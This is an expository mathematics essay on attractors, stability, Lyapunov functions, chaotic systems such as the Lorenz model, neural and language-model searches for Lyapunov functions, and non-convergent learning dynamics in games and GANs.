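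Conley's definition is too strict only for targets with no tolerance, which physical systems hardly ever have. Milnor discusses the map that takes x to x² − c, with c = 1.401155189…, under which almost every starting point in a suitable interval converges to a Cantor set, an infinitely fragmented set containing no interval. Unstable cycles lie arbitrarily close to the Cantor set, so it is not an attractor in Conley's sense. But it lies inside a nested sequence of asymptotically stable sets that shrink down to it, so the target "within 0.001 of the Cantor set" is robust.

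Ruelle (1981), in *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors*, defined attractors in terms of small disturbances, because experiments always have them and computers round their numbers. Roughly, his attractors are sets in which every state can reach every other if arbitrarily small jumps are allowed along the way, and which no state can leave by such jumps. This definition suits the patterns seen on computers, which need not have ordinary basins, but it is a poor definition of a target because such a set need not attract anything. *Attraction and Repulsion* gives the example of a map of the interval from 0 to 1 that never increases x and has fixed points at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Tiny jumps let a state move down past each fixed point towards 0, which is Ruelle's only attractor, but without jumps every state between the fixed points stops before reaching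 0.

### Targets in only some of the variables

Flint wrote in *The ground of optimization* that he had not yet discovered whether dynamical systems theory studies attractors that operate along only some of a system's dimensions. It does, for example by taking as the target the whole set of states in which the relevant variables have the right values. If we add an angle s that never changes to the double-well system, the states with x = 1 form a ring. Every trajectory that starts with positive x converges to this ring while s keeps its initial value. The ring is an attractor in Conley's sense, although no single point on it is.

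The billiard table, which Flint excludes, is a similar case. With friction, all the balls come to rest from any start and after any push. The states in which every velocity is zero therefore form a target set of the kind his definition describes, although the balls have no target positions.

The free variables can keep changing. Milnor gives a map of a cylinder that halves the height t and doubles the angle θ at each step. The height tends to 0 while the angle changes chaotically.

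The other approach, partial stability, splits the state into variables y that should reach 0 and variables z that may do anything. The target is stable with respect to y if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |y| stays below ε whenever it starts below δ, whatever the initial z. It is asymptotically stable with respect to y if y also tends to 0 from all such starts. This form of partial stability is equivalent to stability of the set y = 0, because |y| is the distance from that set. In weaker versions, δ may depend on the initial z.

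Does y then need a law of motion of its own? Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, discusses when a coarse description of a system has well-defined dynamics, which he calls meshing, and argues that a failure of meshing need not be a problem. It is not one here. Take

dy/dt = −(2 + sin z)y, dz/dt = 1.

Because 2 + sin z is never below 1, |y| shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ whatever the value of z, although predicting y exactly requires knowing z.

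Conley's construction can give wrong answers when the free variables can grow without limit, because the target set is then no longer compact. *Attraction and Repulsion* considers the map that moves every point of the plane one unit to the right. The region |y| < eˣ shrinks at each step, and its successive images have only the x-axis in common, yet no point gets closer to the axis. The definition of partial stability handles this case correctly, since |y| never falls.

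Flint describes a person who works to make money as part of an optimizing system with no upper limit on the bank balance, so that there is "no fixed point but rather a continuous gradient". If the balance u grows at a constant rate, du/dt = 1, it approaches no compact set. We can add a point at infinity, but if the two ends of the line meet there, the result is the circle flow above, with infinity at θ = 0. Infinity is then an attractor under Milnor's definition but not under Conley's, because immense debts also lie next to infinity and move away from it. It is simpler to choose a threshold and make the target every balance above it, which the person reaches and never leaves.

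### Cycles, and Flint's satellite

The Dutch engineer Balthasar van der Pol studied electrical circuits that settle into steady oscillation. His equation is

d²x/dt² − μ(1 − x²) dx/dt + x = 0,

where μ is a positive constant. The middle term acts as friction when |x| is above 1 and as negative friction, which adds energy, when |x| is below 1. Small swings therefore grow and large ones shrink. Every trajectory, except the one that rests at 0, converges to the same closed loop, a limit cycle.

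When μ is small the motion is nearly a sine wave of slowly changing amplitude r. Averaging the gain and loss of energy over one swing gives

dr/dt = (μr/2)(1 − r²/4).

Substituting q = r/2 gives dq/dt = (μ/2)(q − q³), which is the double-well equation with a different time scale. The amplitude therefore recovers from a push as x does in the running example, and r returns to 2.

The oscillator's timing does not recover from a push. Suppose the oscillator is at the extreme of its swing, with x = 2 and zero velocity, and a push gives it a velocity of 1. Its amplitude jumps to √5, about 2.24, and then falls back to 2. But it now has to reach the extreme of its swing again, so the push has set it back by about 0.46 units of time, or 7% of a cycle. For small μ, it stays about that far behind forever. A push that changes x from 2 to 3 without changing the velocity causes almost no delay.

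A disturbance generally leaves a permanent shift in timing. The law of motion does not depend on time, so a delayed copy of a trajectory is also a trajectory, and nothing removes the delay. The cycle is asymptotically stable as a set, but the system's timing along it is not. A limit cycle is enough if the goal is to keep a heart beating or a robot walking, but not if a clock must show the right time after someone has stopped and restarted it.

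Flint's *The ground of optimization* at one point mistakenly lists a satellite in orbit as a limit cycle, but a satellite that is pushed does not return even to its old loop. If a satellite on a circular orbit 400 kilometres above the Earth gets a forward push of one metre per second, it moves to a slightly larger orbit and stays there, ignoring the thin air at that height. Each revolution then takes about 2.2 seconds longer, so with every revolution the satellite falls about 17 kilometres further behind where it would have been without the push. The van der Pol oscillator does return to its old loop, and its delay does not grow.

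No orbit under gravity without friction is an attractor under Conley's definition, because the motion preserves volume in the space of positions and velocities. An attractor would need a bounded trapping region that the motion carries into its own interior, and so into a smaller volume. Milnor's definition does allow attractors in volume-preserving systems on a compact space, but Milnor notes that each one coincides with the set of states it attracts, apart from a set of zero volume. Flint's requirement that the target be smaller than the basin rules out little under Conley's definition, but under Milnor's it is needed here to exclude attractors that attract almost no states outside themselves.

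### Strange attractors

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a much simplified model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The divergence is −10 − 1 − 8/3, or about −13.7, so any cloud of states shrinks to roughly a millionth of its volume in one unit of time. The states also stay within bounds. Let V = x² + y² + (z − 38)². Along a trajectory,

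dV/dt = −2[10x² + y² + (8/3)(z − 19)² − (8/3)·19²],

which is negative outside a certain ellipsoid. The ellipsoid fits inside the ball of radius 40 around the point (0, 0, 38), so V falls everywhere on the surface of this ball. The ball is a trapping region, and Conley's definition guarantees an attractor of zero volume inside it.

This does not yet prove that the attractor is chaotic. Computer plots show trajectories that loop around one of two lobes a few times, switch to the other and never seem to repeat, but a stable cycle with an extremely long period could look the same. Warwick Tucker ruled this out in 1999 with a computer-assisted proof that rigorously bounded every rounding error. He showed that the attractor is chaotic, remains chaotic under small changes to the equations, and has a single physical measure.

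A physical measure describes how much time a trajectory spends in each part of the attractor. *On Ilyashenko's Statistical Attractors* (2011) uses the standard definition. A probability distribution μ on the states is physical if there is a set of starting states with positive volume from which, for every continuous function g,

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ g(state at time t) dt → ∫ g dμ as T → ∞.

In other words, the average over time along one trajectory equals the average over the distribution. This requirement differs from convergence to a set. *Wild Milnor attractors accumulated by lower dimensional dynamics* (2011) notes that a physical measure that cannot be split into separate invariant parts implies a minimal Milnor attractor, but the measure's basin is more restrictive because the time averages of its trajectories must also match the measure.

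Some of the Lorenz averages follow from the equations without simulation. The equations are unchanged if x and y both change sign, and there is only one physical measure, so the long-run average of x is 0. Since x² stays bounded, its rate of change averages to zero, so the averages of xy and x² are equal. The same argument applied to z shows that the average of xy is 8/3 times the average of z. Simulations put the average of z at about 23.5, so x² averages about 63.

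The state itself is hard to predict far ahead, because the distance between nearby trajectories on the Lorenz attractor grows on average like e^(0.9t). An error of one millionth grows to the order of 1 in about 15 units of time, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by fewer than 8 units. Ruelle recalls that Lorenz suggested this as an explanation for the difficulty of long-range weather forecasts.

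In *The ground of optimization*, Flint relates robustness to the textbook requirement that a solution should change continuously with its starting state, which he paraphrases as behaviour that is "not too chaotic". But Lorenz's chaotic system meets that requirement. For any fixed time, a small enough change in the starting state changes the state at that time by as little as we like, though the sensitivity grows as that time gets later. The double well also meets the requirement, even though solutions starting at 0.001 and −0.001 end up two units apart.

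A chaotic set can therefore be a target in Flint's sense, since it can have a broad basin and the system can return to it after a displacement. The displacement doesn't change the long-run averages, but after a while the path the system would otherwise have taken is no longer a useful guide to its state. Someone can rely on such a system to give a typical value of z or to keep the state in the ball, but not to make x positive at time 100, unless they know the starting state to about 40 decimal places.

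## Does every converging system have an objective that it descends?

Flint's square-root program descends an objective because its programmer wrote one. The van der Pol oscillator settles onto its cycle from almost every starting point, although nobody wrote an objective for it. Lyapunov's direct method proves that a set is stable by finding a function that decreases along nearby trajectories. Converse theorems prove that such a function exists if the set is stable.

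### Building the function out of the motion

Lyapunov proved the converse for linear systems himself. The Uruguayan mathematician José Luis Massera found a general construction in 1949, as Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, recounts. The idea is to score each starting state by its distance from the target, added up over the whole future. For a fixed point at 0, the simplest version is

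V(x) = ∫₀^∞ |x(t)|² dt,

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x. V is zero at the fixed point and positive elsewhere. As the system moves, the stretch of trajectory behind it drops out of the integral, so V falls at the rate |x|². For dx/dt = −x the trajectory is xe⁻ᵗ, and

V(x) = x² ∫₀^∞ e⁻²ᵗ dt = x²/2.

Integrating squared distance doesn't always work. Under dx/dt = −x³, x(t)² = x²/(1 + 2x²t), which shrinks so slowly that the integral is infinite. Massera therefore allowed other functions of distance, chosen to suit the speed of convergence. Here the fourth power works, and its integral is again x²/2.

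In the double-well system, adding up the squared distance from 1 gives

V(x) = ln((1 + x)²/(4x))

for every positive x. This function is zero at 1 and grows without limit as x approaches 0, so it marks the edge of the basin, which the quartic x⁴/4 − x²/2 did not. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov made a method of this. He showed that every asymptotically stable fixed point has a Lyapunov function that stays below 1 throughout the basin and rises to 1 at its edge. In the double-well system, 1 − e⁻ⱽ = ((1 − x)/(1 + x))² is such a function.

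In the mid-1950s Massera and the Czech mathematician Jaroslav Kurzweil proved almost simultaneously that the Lyapunov function can be made infinitely smooth, even if the law of motion is only continuous. Later versions of the theorem cover closed sets as well as points, so the van der Pol cycle has a Lyapunov function too.

The theorems require asymptotic stability, and convergence alone is not enough. Under the circle flow dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ, for example, every trajectory converges to θ = 0. Let V be a continuous function of the state that never increases along a trajectory. A trajectory that starts at a small positive angle δ passes through every angle from δ around to 0, so V at those angles lies between V(δ) and V(0). As δ shrinks, V(δ) tends to V(0), so V must be constant on the whole circle. This system therefore has no continuous objective that it descends.

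### Conley's single function

Massera's function covers one attractor and its basin. Conley's 1978 theorem gives one function for a whole compact state space, however many attractors it contains. We can make the double-well system's state space compact by restricting x to the interval from −2 to 2, which no trajectory leaves.

The proof begins by pairing each attractor A with its dual repeller A*. *Compositionality of Global Dynamics in Product and Skew-Product Systems* (Kalies and Wehbe, 2026) defines A* as the set of states whose trajectories have no limit points in A. A trajectory through any state outside both sets approaches A forwards in time and, if it extends backwards forever, approaches A* backwards in time. The double well has five such pairs if we count the empty set as an attractor.

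| Attractor A | Dual repeller A* | States in neither |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Everything | None |
| {1} | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2, except 0 and 1 |
| {−1} | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0, except −1 and 0 |
| {−1, 1} | {0} | Everything except −1, 0 and 1 |
| −1 to 1 | Empty set | Everything beyond −1 and 1 |

Only the states −1, 0 and 1 belong to A or A* in every row. Conley proved that the states with this property are exactly the chain recurrent ones. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), a paper on learning in games, defines these using chains that alternate between following the motion for at least a time τ and jumping a distance of at most ε. A state is chain recurrent if, for every τ and every positive ε, some chain leads from the state back to itself.

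For one half of the proof, suppose a state lies outside both A and A*. Its trajectory enters a trapping region around A that does not contain the state. Small enough jumps cannot carry it out of this region, so it never returns to where it started. For the other half, suppose a state x cannot return to itself by jumps of size ε. The set of states that chains from x can reach is then a trapping region that does not contain x, and x moves into it. So x lies outside both the attractor A inside this region and the corresponding A*, as *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (2017) explains in more detail.

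Next, Conley constructed for each pair a continuous function that is 0 on A, 1 on A* and strictly falling along trajectories in between. There are at most countably many pairs, so we can number the functions h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and add them up with shrinking weights:

L = (2/3)h₁ + (2/9)h₂ + (2/27)h₃ + …

A state that is not chain recurrent lies between some A and its A*, so at least one term of L falls there and none rises. At a chain recurrent state, every h is constant at 0 or 1. The powers of 3 give different patterns of zeros and ones different values of L, so L also separates the components of the chain recurrent set, the groups of states that chains connect in both directions. This makes L a complete Lyapunov function. The quartic for the double well is not quite one, because it has the same value at −1 and 1.

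L falls everywhere outside the chain recurrent set, but that set can be the whole space, and *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (2026) points out that such systems are easy to construct. In the circle flow, for example, a tiny jump past 0 is enough to start another lap, so every point is chain recurrent and L is constant. L is also constant along a limit cycle and throughout the Lorenz attractor.

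### The order among attractors

The union of two attractors is an attractor, and the intersection of two contains a largest attractor, which may be empty. The attractors of a system therefore form a lattice, an ordered collection in which any two members have a smallest member above them and a largest member below them. This lattice encodes the information about direction in Conley's theorem. According to Kalies and Wehbe, it determines an order on the components of the chain recurrent set, and trajectories only go down in this order. In the double-well system, 0 is above both −1 and 1, but neither −1 nor 1 is above the other.

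When two systems run side by side without interacting, the lattice of the pair can contain attractors that don't come from choosing one attractor of each system. *Composition of attractor lattices* (Wehbe, 2026) gives an example with two copies of dx/dt = x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1. Each copy has two non-empty attractors, the point 1 and the whole interval, so choosing one from each copy gives four attractors of the pair. The pair also has a fifth, made up of the two sides of the square where x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1. Every starting point except (0, 0) leads to it. The first four attractors correspond to targets that require each copy to reach its own chosen attractor, while the fifth requires only that at least one copy reach 1.

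Kalies and Wehbe prove that for continuous flows, every attractor of the pair is a union of such combinations. This can fail for systems that move in steps. For example, two lamps might each switch between on and off at every step. Each lamp alone has one non-empty attractor, the set {on, off}. Together they have two separate cycles, one in which the lamps match and one in which they are opposite. Each cycle is an attractor of the pair, but neither is a union of such combinations. Whether the lamps match never changes, and no fact about either lamp alone would reveal whether they do.

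### Steepest descent with a suitable ruler

A system with a Lyapunov function moves downhill, but it need not take the steepest way down, as gradient descent does. Consider

dx/dt = −x − y, dy/dt = x − y.

The function V = (x² + y²)/2 decreases at the rate x² + y² along every trajectory, so every trajectory converges to the origin, but along a spiral. At the point (1, 0), the velocity is (−1, 1), while V decreases fastest in the direction (−1, 0), straight toward the origin.

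"Steepest" means the greatest fall per unit of distance, so the steepest direction depends on how we measure distance. In 2012 Tomáš Bárta, Ralph Chill and Eva Fašangová proved that every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function V, one that falls along every trajectory except at fixed points, is a gradient system for a suitable measure of distance. They split any small step into a part along the velocity and a part along the level curve of V, and define the two parts as perpendicular. If r is the rate at which V falls, a step of c times the velocity plus u along the level curve has squared length c²r + |u|².

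At (1, 0), where r = 1, a step equal to the velocity has length 1 and lowers V by 1, to first order. The inward step (−1, 0) is the velocity plus (0, −1), so it lowers V by the same amount but has length √2. With lengths measured this way, the spiral is the path of steepest descent.

This measure of distance works only away from the fixed points. No such measure works at the origin of this example, because a gradient system with a smooth measure of distance cannot spiral into a fixed point in this way. Elsewhere, distance is defined using the law of motion, so the theorem does not independently explain why the system moves as it does. Its value is more practical. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* writes systems with a Lyapunov function in a related form, as a matrix multiplied by the slope of V, and uses that form to design numerical simulations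 that prevent time-stepping errors from making V rise.

### What an implicit objective is worth

Every asymptotically stable attractor has a Lyapunov function, so the existence of one does not distinguish systems that seek a goal from systems that merely settle. If Bedau's marble in a bowl and a mammal regulating the water in its blood both return to a stable state, both have an implicit objective in this sense.

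The Lyapunov function is also far from unique. Kellett notes that for a linear system we may choose any positive definite quadratic function as the rate of fall and solve for a Lyapunov function that falls at that rate. *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) gives the example of two variables that each decay at the same rate, dx₀/dt = −x₀ and dx₁/dt = −x₁. Then a₀x₀² + a₁x₁² falls for any positive a₀ and a₁. If this were the system's objective, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ would express how much x₀ matters compared with x₁, but the motion is the same whatever the ratio.

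Even the ranking of outcomes can be arbitrary. Double the quartic of the double-well system for positive x and leave it alone for negative x. The new function still falls along every trajectory, but it is −1/2 at 1 and −1/4 at −1, so 1 now looks like the better outcome. Doubling the other side reverses the preference. The law of motion ranks 0 above both attractors and leaves the rest open. (Random noise can single out one function, the quasi-potential, because it makes some climbs more likely than others.)

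Saying that x goes to 1 because it descends ln((1 + x)²/(4x)) would also be circular, because we obtained this function by following each trajectory to 1 and adding up its distances from 1.

A similar complaint applies to the claim that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, since any behaviour is optimal under a function that assigns 1 to the history that actually happens and 0 to every other. The Lyapunov case is somewhat better, because V must depend only on the present state. A system that returns to an earlier state cannot have lowered such a function on the way, so neither a frictionless pendulum nor the circle flow has a strict Lyapunov function. Having an objective in this sense is a real restriction, but it's the same restriction as asymptotic stability.

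If we find the function independently of the trajectories, however, we can use it to make predictions about them. The energy of a pendulum depends on its mass, its length and gravity, which we can measure while it hangs still. The energy alone lets us predict that a pendulum hanging on a rigid one-metre rod will not go over the top if a push gives the weight a speed below 2√(gl), about 6.3 metres per second. Friction can only lower the energy, so we do not need to know how strong it is. Likewise, we can find the objective (x² − 2)² by reading Flint's program before running it, and work out which changes to x the program will recover from.

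To find how strong a lasting disturbance a state can withstand, we need a measure of distance as well as an objective. The steepest slope of the double-well quartic between 0 and 1 is 0.385, which is also the strongest constant push that a state in the right-hand well can withstand. The version with the doubled right side has a steepest slope of 0.77 there, which overestimates this limit unless we also change the measure of distance. Both functions give the correct basin, but only the quartic gives the correct restoring force under ordinary distance.

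### Existence is not discovery

The converse theorems do not help much in finding a function, since their constructions use the trajectories that Lyapunov's method was designed to avoid. One common approach is to search among polynomials. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstić and Pablo Parrilo showed in 2011 that this can fail for a very simple system:

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.

Every trajectory converges to the origin, and V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves it. Its rate of change is

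dV/dt = −2[x²(1 − y + y²) + y²]/(1 + x²),

which is negative away from the origin because 1 − y + y² is never below 3/4.

No polynomial works because x can grow very large before it shrinks. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the solution, x(t) = x₀e⁻ᵗ exp(y₀(1 − e⁻ᵗ)) and y(t) = y₀e⁻ᵗ. Starting from (10, 10), x peaks at e⁹, about 8,100, when y has fallen to 1. Between these two points, the polynomial x² + y² rises from 200 to about 66 million, while the logarithmic function falls from about 105 to 19. In general, a trajectory that starts at (k, k) passes through (eᵏ⁻¹, 1). A polynomial's value at the start grows like a power of k, but its value at the later point grows exponentially, so for large k the polynomial must rise along the trajectory. (If the polynomial does not depend on x when y = 1, the same argument works at another value of y.) The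 2018 paper also rules out ratios of polynomials.

The obstacle in this system is far from the origin. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) notes that a quadratic function is enough near the origin, then constructs a system of degree seven that has no polynomial Lyapunov function even locally. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives a system of degree three in two variables that also has none, even locally. Failing to find a polynomial objective therefore doesn't show that a system doesn't converge.

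Alfarano and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to guess Lyapunov functions. They produced the training examples backwards, first picking a random function V and then building a law of motion from two parts, one that points down the slope of V and one that runs along its level surfaces, so that V could not rise. A separate program checked every guess.

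On randomly generated polynomial systems with two to five equations, their best model found a Lyapunov function for 10.1%, against 2.1% for the best existing neural tool and 0.7% for a standard polynomial search. A second model, also trained on non-polynomial systems, found one for 12.7% of random non-polynomial systems. These percentages understate the models' ability, because an unknown number of the random systems are unstable and so have no Lyapunov function. The researchers also gave 25 master's students half an hour to solve three polynomial problems each, all from a set that the standard search could already solve. The students solved 9.33% of their problems, while the first model solved 84% of problems of that type.

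*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) uses a small language model to propose only the terms of the Lyapunov function, such as x₁² or x₁eˣ¹, and a numerical optimizer to find the coefficients. It succeeded on 326 of 600 generated systems (54%), while the 2024 transformer succeeded on 141. On 109 systems from the control literature, it succeeded on 92 and the transformer on 41. The transformer did much better on these 600 systems than in its original tests, so success rates from the two papers are not comparable.

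Much of the improvement came from the division of labour. When Fu and colleagues kept only the terms from the 2024 transformer's guesses and fitted new coefficients, its successes rose from 141 to 263. Their method also often found functions unlike the published ones. For the system

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂,

the published function has eight terms with coefficients such as 3.421 and 0.20294, and theirs is x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². A little algebra confirms that it falls wherever x₁² is below about 2.6, except at the origin. Neither function has a better claim to be what the system is "really" minimizing.

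Fu and colleagues accepted some functions after numerical checks that fell short of a proof. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) required either an automated solver to establish that no counterexample exists or a proof that the proof assistant Lean could check. When a candidate failed, the language model received the counterexample or the unfinished proof and tried again. LLM2Cert solved 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 63 when it had only one attempt. Some of the problems asked for a proof that a system avoids a dangerous region, which does not require convergence.

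Five earlier methods together claimed 19 successes on the 51 problems that at least one of them could attempt, but only 11 met the strict standard's exact conditions. A reinforcement-learning method from 2025 had one success in seven attempts, but that one did not meet the conditions. Cao and colleagues' system verified 40 of the 51.

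## What happens in games and learning when no single objective drives the motion?

In a game, each player changes their own choice to improve their own result, and the motion of the joint state combines all these changes. Even if each player descends an objective, the joint motion may not descend any single objective. The same problem arises in machine learning, for example in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where one neural network learns to produce realistic data while another learns to tell that data from real data.

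### Descent and rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, split the motion into two parts. Suppose each player has a loss, a function of everybody's choices, and changes their own variables in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. Let z be the combined state of all the players, measured from a fixed point. Near that point the law of motion is approximately

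dz/dt = −Hz,

where −H is the Jacobian matrix, which holds the rate of change of each velocity with respect to each variable. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part R:

S = (H + Hᵀ)/2, R = (H − Hᵀ)/2,

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged.

The motion −Sz is steepest descent on the function ½zᵀSz. The motion −Rz is always at right angles to z, so on its own it rotates the state around the fixed point at a constant distance. The spiral dx/dt = −x − y, dy/dt = x − y from the previous section combines a direct pull inwards with a rotation. The split depends on how we measure distance, since stretching one axis changes both S and R.

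If R is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the joint motion is steepest descent of a single function, as if the players shared an objective. If S is zero everywhere, the motion conserves the length of the players' combined gradient. Balduzzi and colleagues call such a game Hamiltonian, after the energy function of classical mechanics.

Opposed interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for rotation. If player 1 controls x and has the loss x² + y², while player 2 controls y and has the loss −(x² + y²), one player's loss is the other's gain. But the slope of each player's loss in their own variable doesn't depend on the other's choice, so the joint motion is gradient descent on x² − y² and does not rotate.

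The smallest game that rotates has one player lowering xy by changing x while the other raises it by changing y:

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x.

The rate of change of x² + y² is −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the state circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) forever, completing a circle every 2π units of time. Each player's changes push xy in the direction that player wants, since player 1's lower it at the rate y² and player 2's raise it at the rate x².

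A computer moves the state in steps of size η, from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), because it follows a tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. With η = 0.1, the distance is about 1.64 times as large after 100 steps. Covering the same time with 1,000 steps of 0.01 reduces the growth to about 5%, but no constant step size stops it. If the steps shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the distance levels off at about 1.92 times its initial value, and the state keeps circling.

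### Learning rules that never settle

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a penny if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability 1/2.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a broad family of learning rules called Follow the Regularized Leader. Each player keeps a running total of what each option would have earned so far, and plays the mixture of options with the highest total after subtracting a penalty that depends on the mixture. Common penalties discourage the player from relying on a single option. One choice of penalty gives the replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection. If p and q are the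 two players' probabilities of heads, the replicator dynamics for Matching Pennies are

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1), dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant, so the state moves round a closed loop.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often in any two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their options. This holds whatever penalties the players use. The proof tracks the differences between each player's running totals. These change at rates that depend only on the opponent's strategy, so the motion has zero divergence and preserves volume. A conserved quantity keeps the differences bounded, and Poincaré proved in 1890 that bounded, volume-preserving motion must return in this way. According to *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum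 Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019), the conserved quantity corresponds to the players' total distance from equilibrium.

If no equilibrium uses every option, the players gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it.

These players still learn well as measured by regret, the average amount by which the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have beaten the strategies they actually played. Under these rules, regret is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponents do. In Matching Pennies, the average of p over each loop is also exactly 1/2, because the logarithm of q/(1 − q) changes at the rate −2(2p − 1) and returns to its initial value. Learning therefore finds the equilibrium in average play but not in play at any given moment.

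### Remedies for rotation

The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, and uses them to take the real step from the original state. In the xy game, each real step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is less than 1 for η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to about 61% of its initial value after 100 steps. The optimistic gradient method computes fewer gradients by reusing the one from the previous trial point, and it also converges in this game if the steps are small enough.

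Versions of both methods provably converge in zero-sum games when the gradients are exact. With noisy gradients, they can fail to converge unless they also reduce the noise or adapt their step sizes.

Consensus optimization adds a motion that shrinks the players' combined gradient. That gradient is zero at every fixed point, good or bad, so the added motion can lead the players to a bad one. Balduzzi and colleagues consider two players who both have the loss −κ(x² + y²)/2, with κ positive, so both do better the farther they are from the origin. If the weight on the added motion is above 1/κ, they end up at the origin, the worst state for both.

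Balduzzi and colleagues' own method, symplectic gradient adjustment, corrects only for the rotation R. It therefore leaves the dynamics of potential games unchanged, and under mild conditions it leads to equilibrium in Hamiltonian games. It too can pull the state into an unstable equilibrium when a weak outward push accompanies a strong rotation, so the full algorithm estimates when to reverse the correction.

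One test of the adjusted method used a game with losses x²/2 + 10xy and y²/2 − 10xy. The continuous motion converges like e⁻ᵗ, but ordinary gradient steps diverge unless the step size η is below 2/101, because the rotation is ten times as strong as the pull toward the origin. The adjusted method converged at η = 0.032, above that limit. In a small GAN test with data in 16 clusters, ordinary training collapsed onto some of the clusters and later jumped between them, while adjusted training reproduced all 16.

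### Attractors that contain no solution

These guarantees can disappear after a small change to the game. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, consider

Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

which player 1 lowers by changing x and player 2 raises by changing y. The motion is dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³). Differentiating the second equation and writing w = √3·y gives

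d²w/dt² − ε(1 − w²) dw/dt + w = 0,

which is van der Pol's equation with μ = ε. Every trajectory except the one at rest at the origin therefore converges to a limit cycle. For small ε the cycle is nearly a circle of radius 2/√3, about 1.15, and the only fixed point lies at its centre.

Hsieh and colleagues proved that many methods, including extragradient and optimistic ones, eventually follow the continuous motion if their steps shrink at a suitable rate. If the steps are also small enough from the beginning, any of these methods that starts near an attractor converges to it with a probability as close to 1 as we like. The cycle in this example therefore traps extragradient and optimistic methods as well as ordinary gradient steps.

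The outcome depends on the step size. With ε = 0.01 and a constant η of 0.1, the inward drift of the extragradient method exceeds the outward push near the origin, so a state that starts near the origin converges to it. But the origin is not a solution either, because when x is 0, player 2 gains by moving y slightly up or down.

Their second example is meant to show a good solution that the methods miss:

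Φ(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + f(x) − f(y), where f(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

The example has a stable fixed point near (0.08, 0.41), surrounded by an unstable cycle that repels trajectories approaching from outside, which end up on another cycle. However, the fixed point fails the paper's own definition of a solution, which requires that neither player can gain by moving alone. If x stays at 0.08, player 2 can gain by moving y from 0.41 to 0.6 or to 0.2, which raises Φ. The state stays near this point only because player 1 responds to player 2's moves. The example therefore shows that even a stable fixed point need not be a state both players would choose to keep, which is slightly different from its stated purpose.

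Whether such cycles occur in the training of large GANs was an open question when Hsieh and colleagues wrote.

### Can any rule lead every start to equilibrium?

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a game in which no rule for finding equilibria succeeds, if the next state must depend continuously on the present one, without randomness or memory. A rule succeeds if its chain recurrent set (the states that can return to themselves by way of tiny jumps) is exactly the set of Nash equilibria.

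The game has two players with three strategies each, so its strategy space is four-dimensional. Its equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments. If a successful rule existed, the loop would be an attractor whose basin is the whole strategy space, and the motion would carry that space into a thin tube around the loop. But the strategy space has no hole and the tube does, and a continuous motion cannot create a hole in this way, just as we cannot push every point of a disc to its rim without tearing it. Some states must therefore stay away from the loop.

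The theorem does not rule out reaching an equilibrium from every start. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a trivial rule does this in every game by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. In the loop game, this rule fails the stricter test because its chain recurrent set contains only the chosen point. We can make the other equilibria fixed points by slowing the motion to zero there, but the chain recurrent set is then too large, because a state can travel from one equilibrium through the interior to the chosen one and return around the loop by tiny jumps.

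The loop game is also degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost all games lack. *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, an earlier version of the 2023 paper, constructs a successful rule for any nondegenerate game. The rule moves straight towards one equilibrium and slows down at the others.

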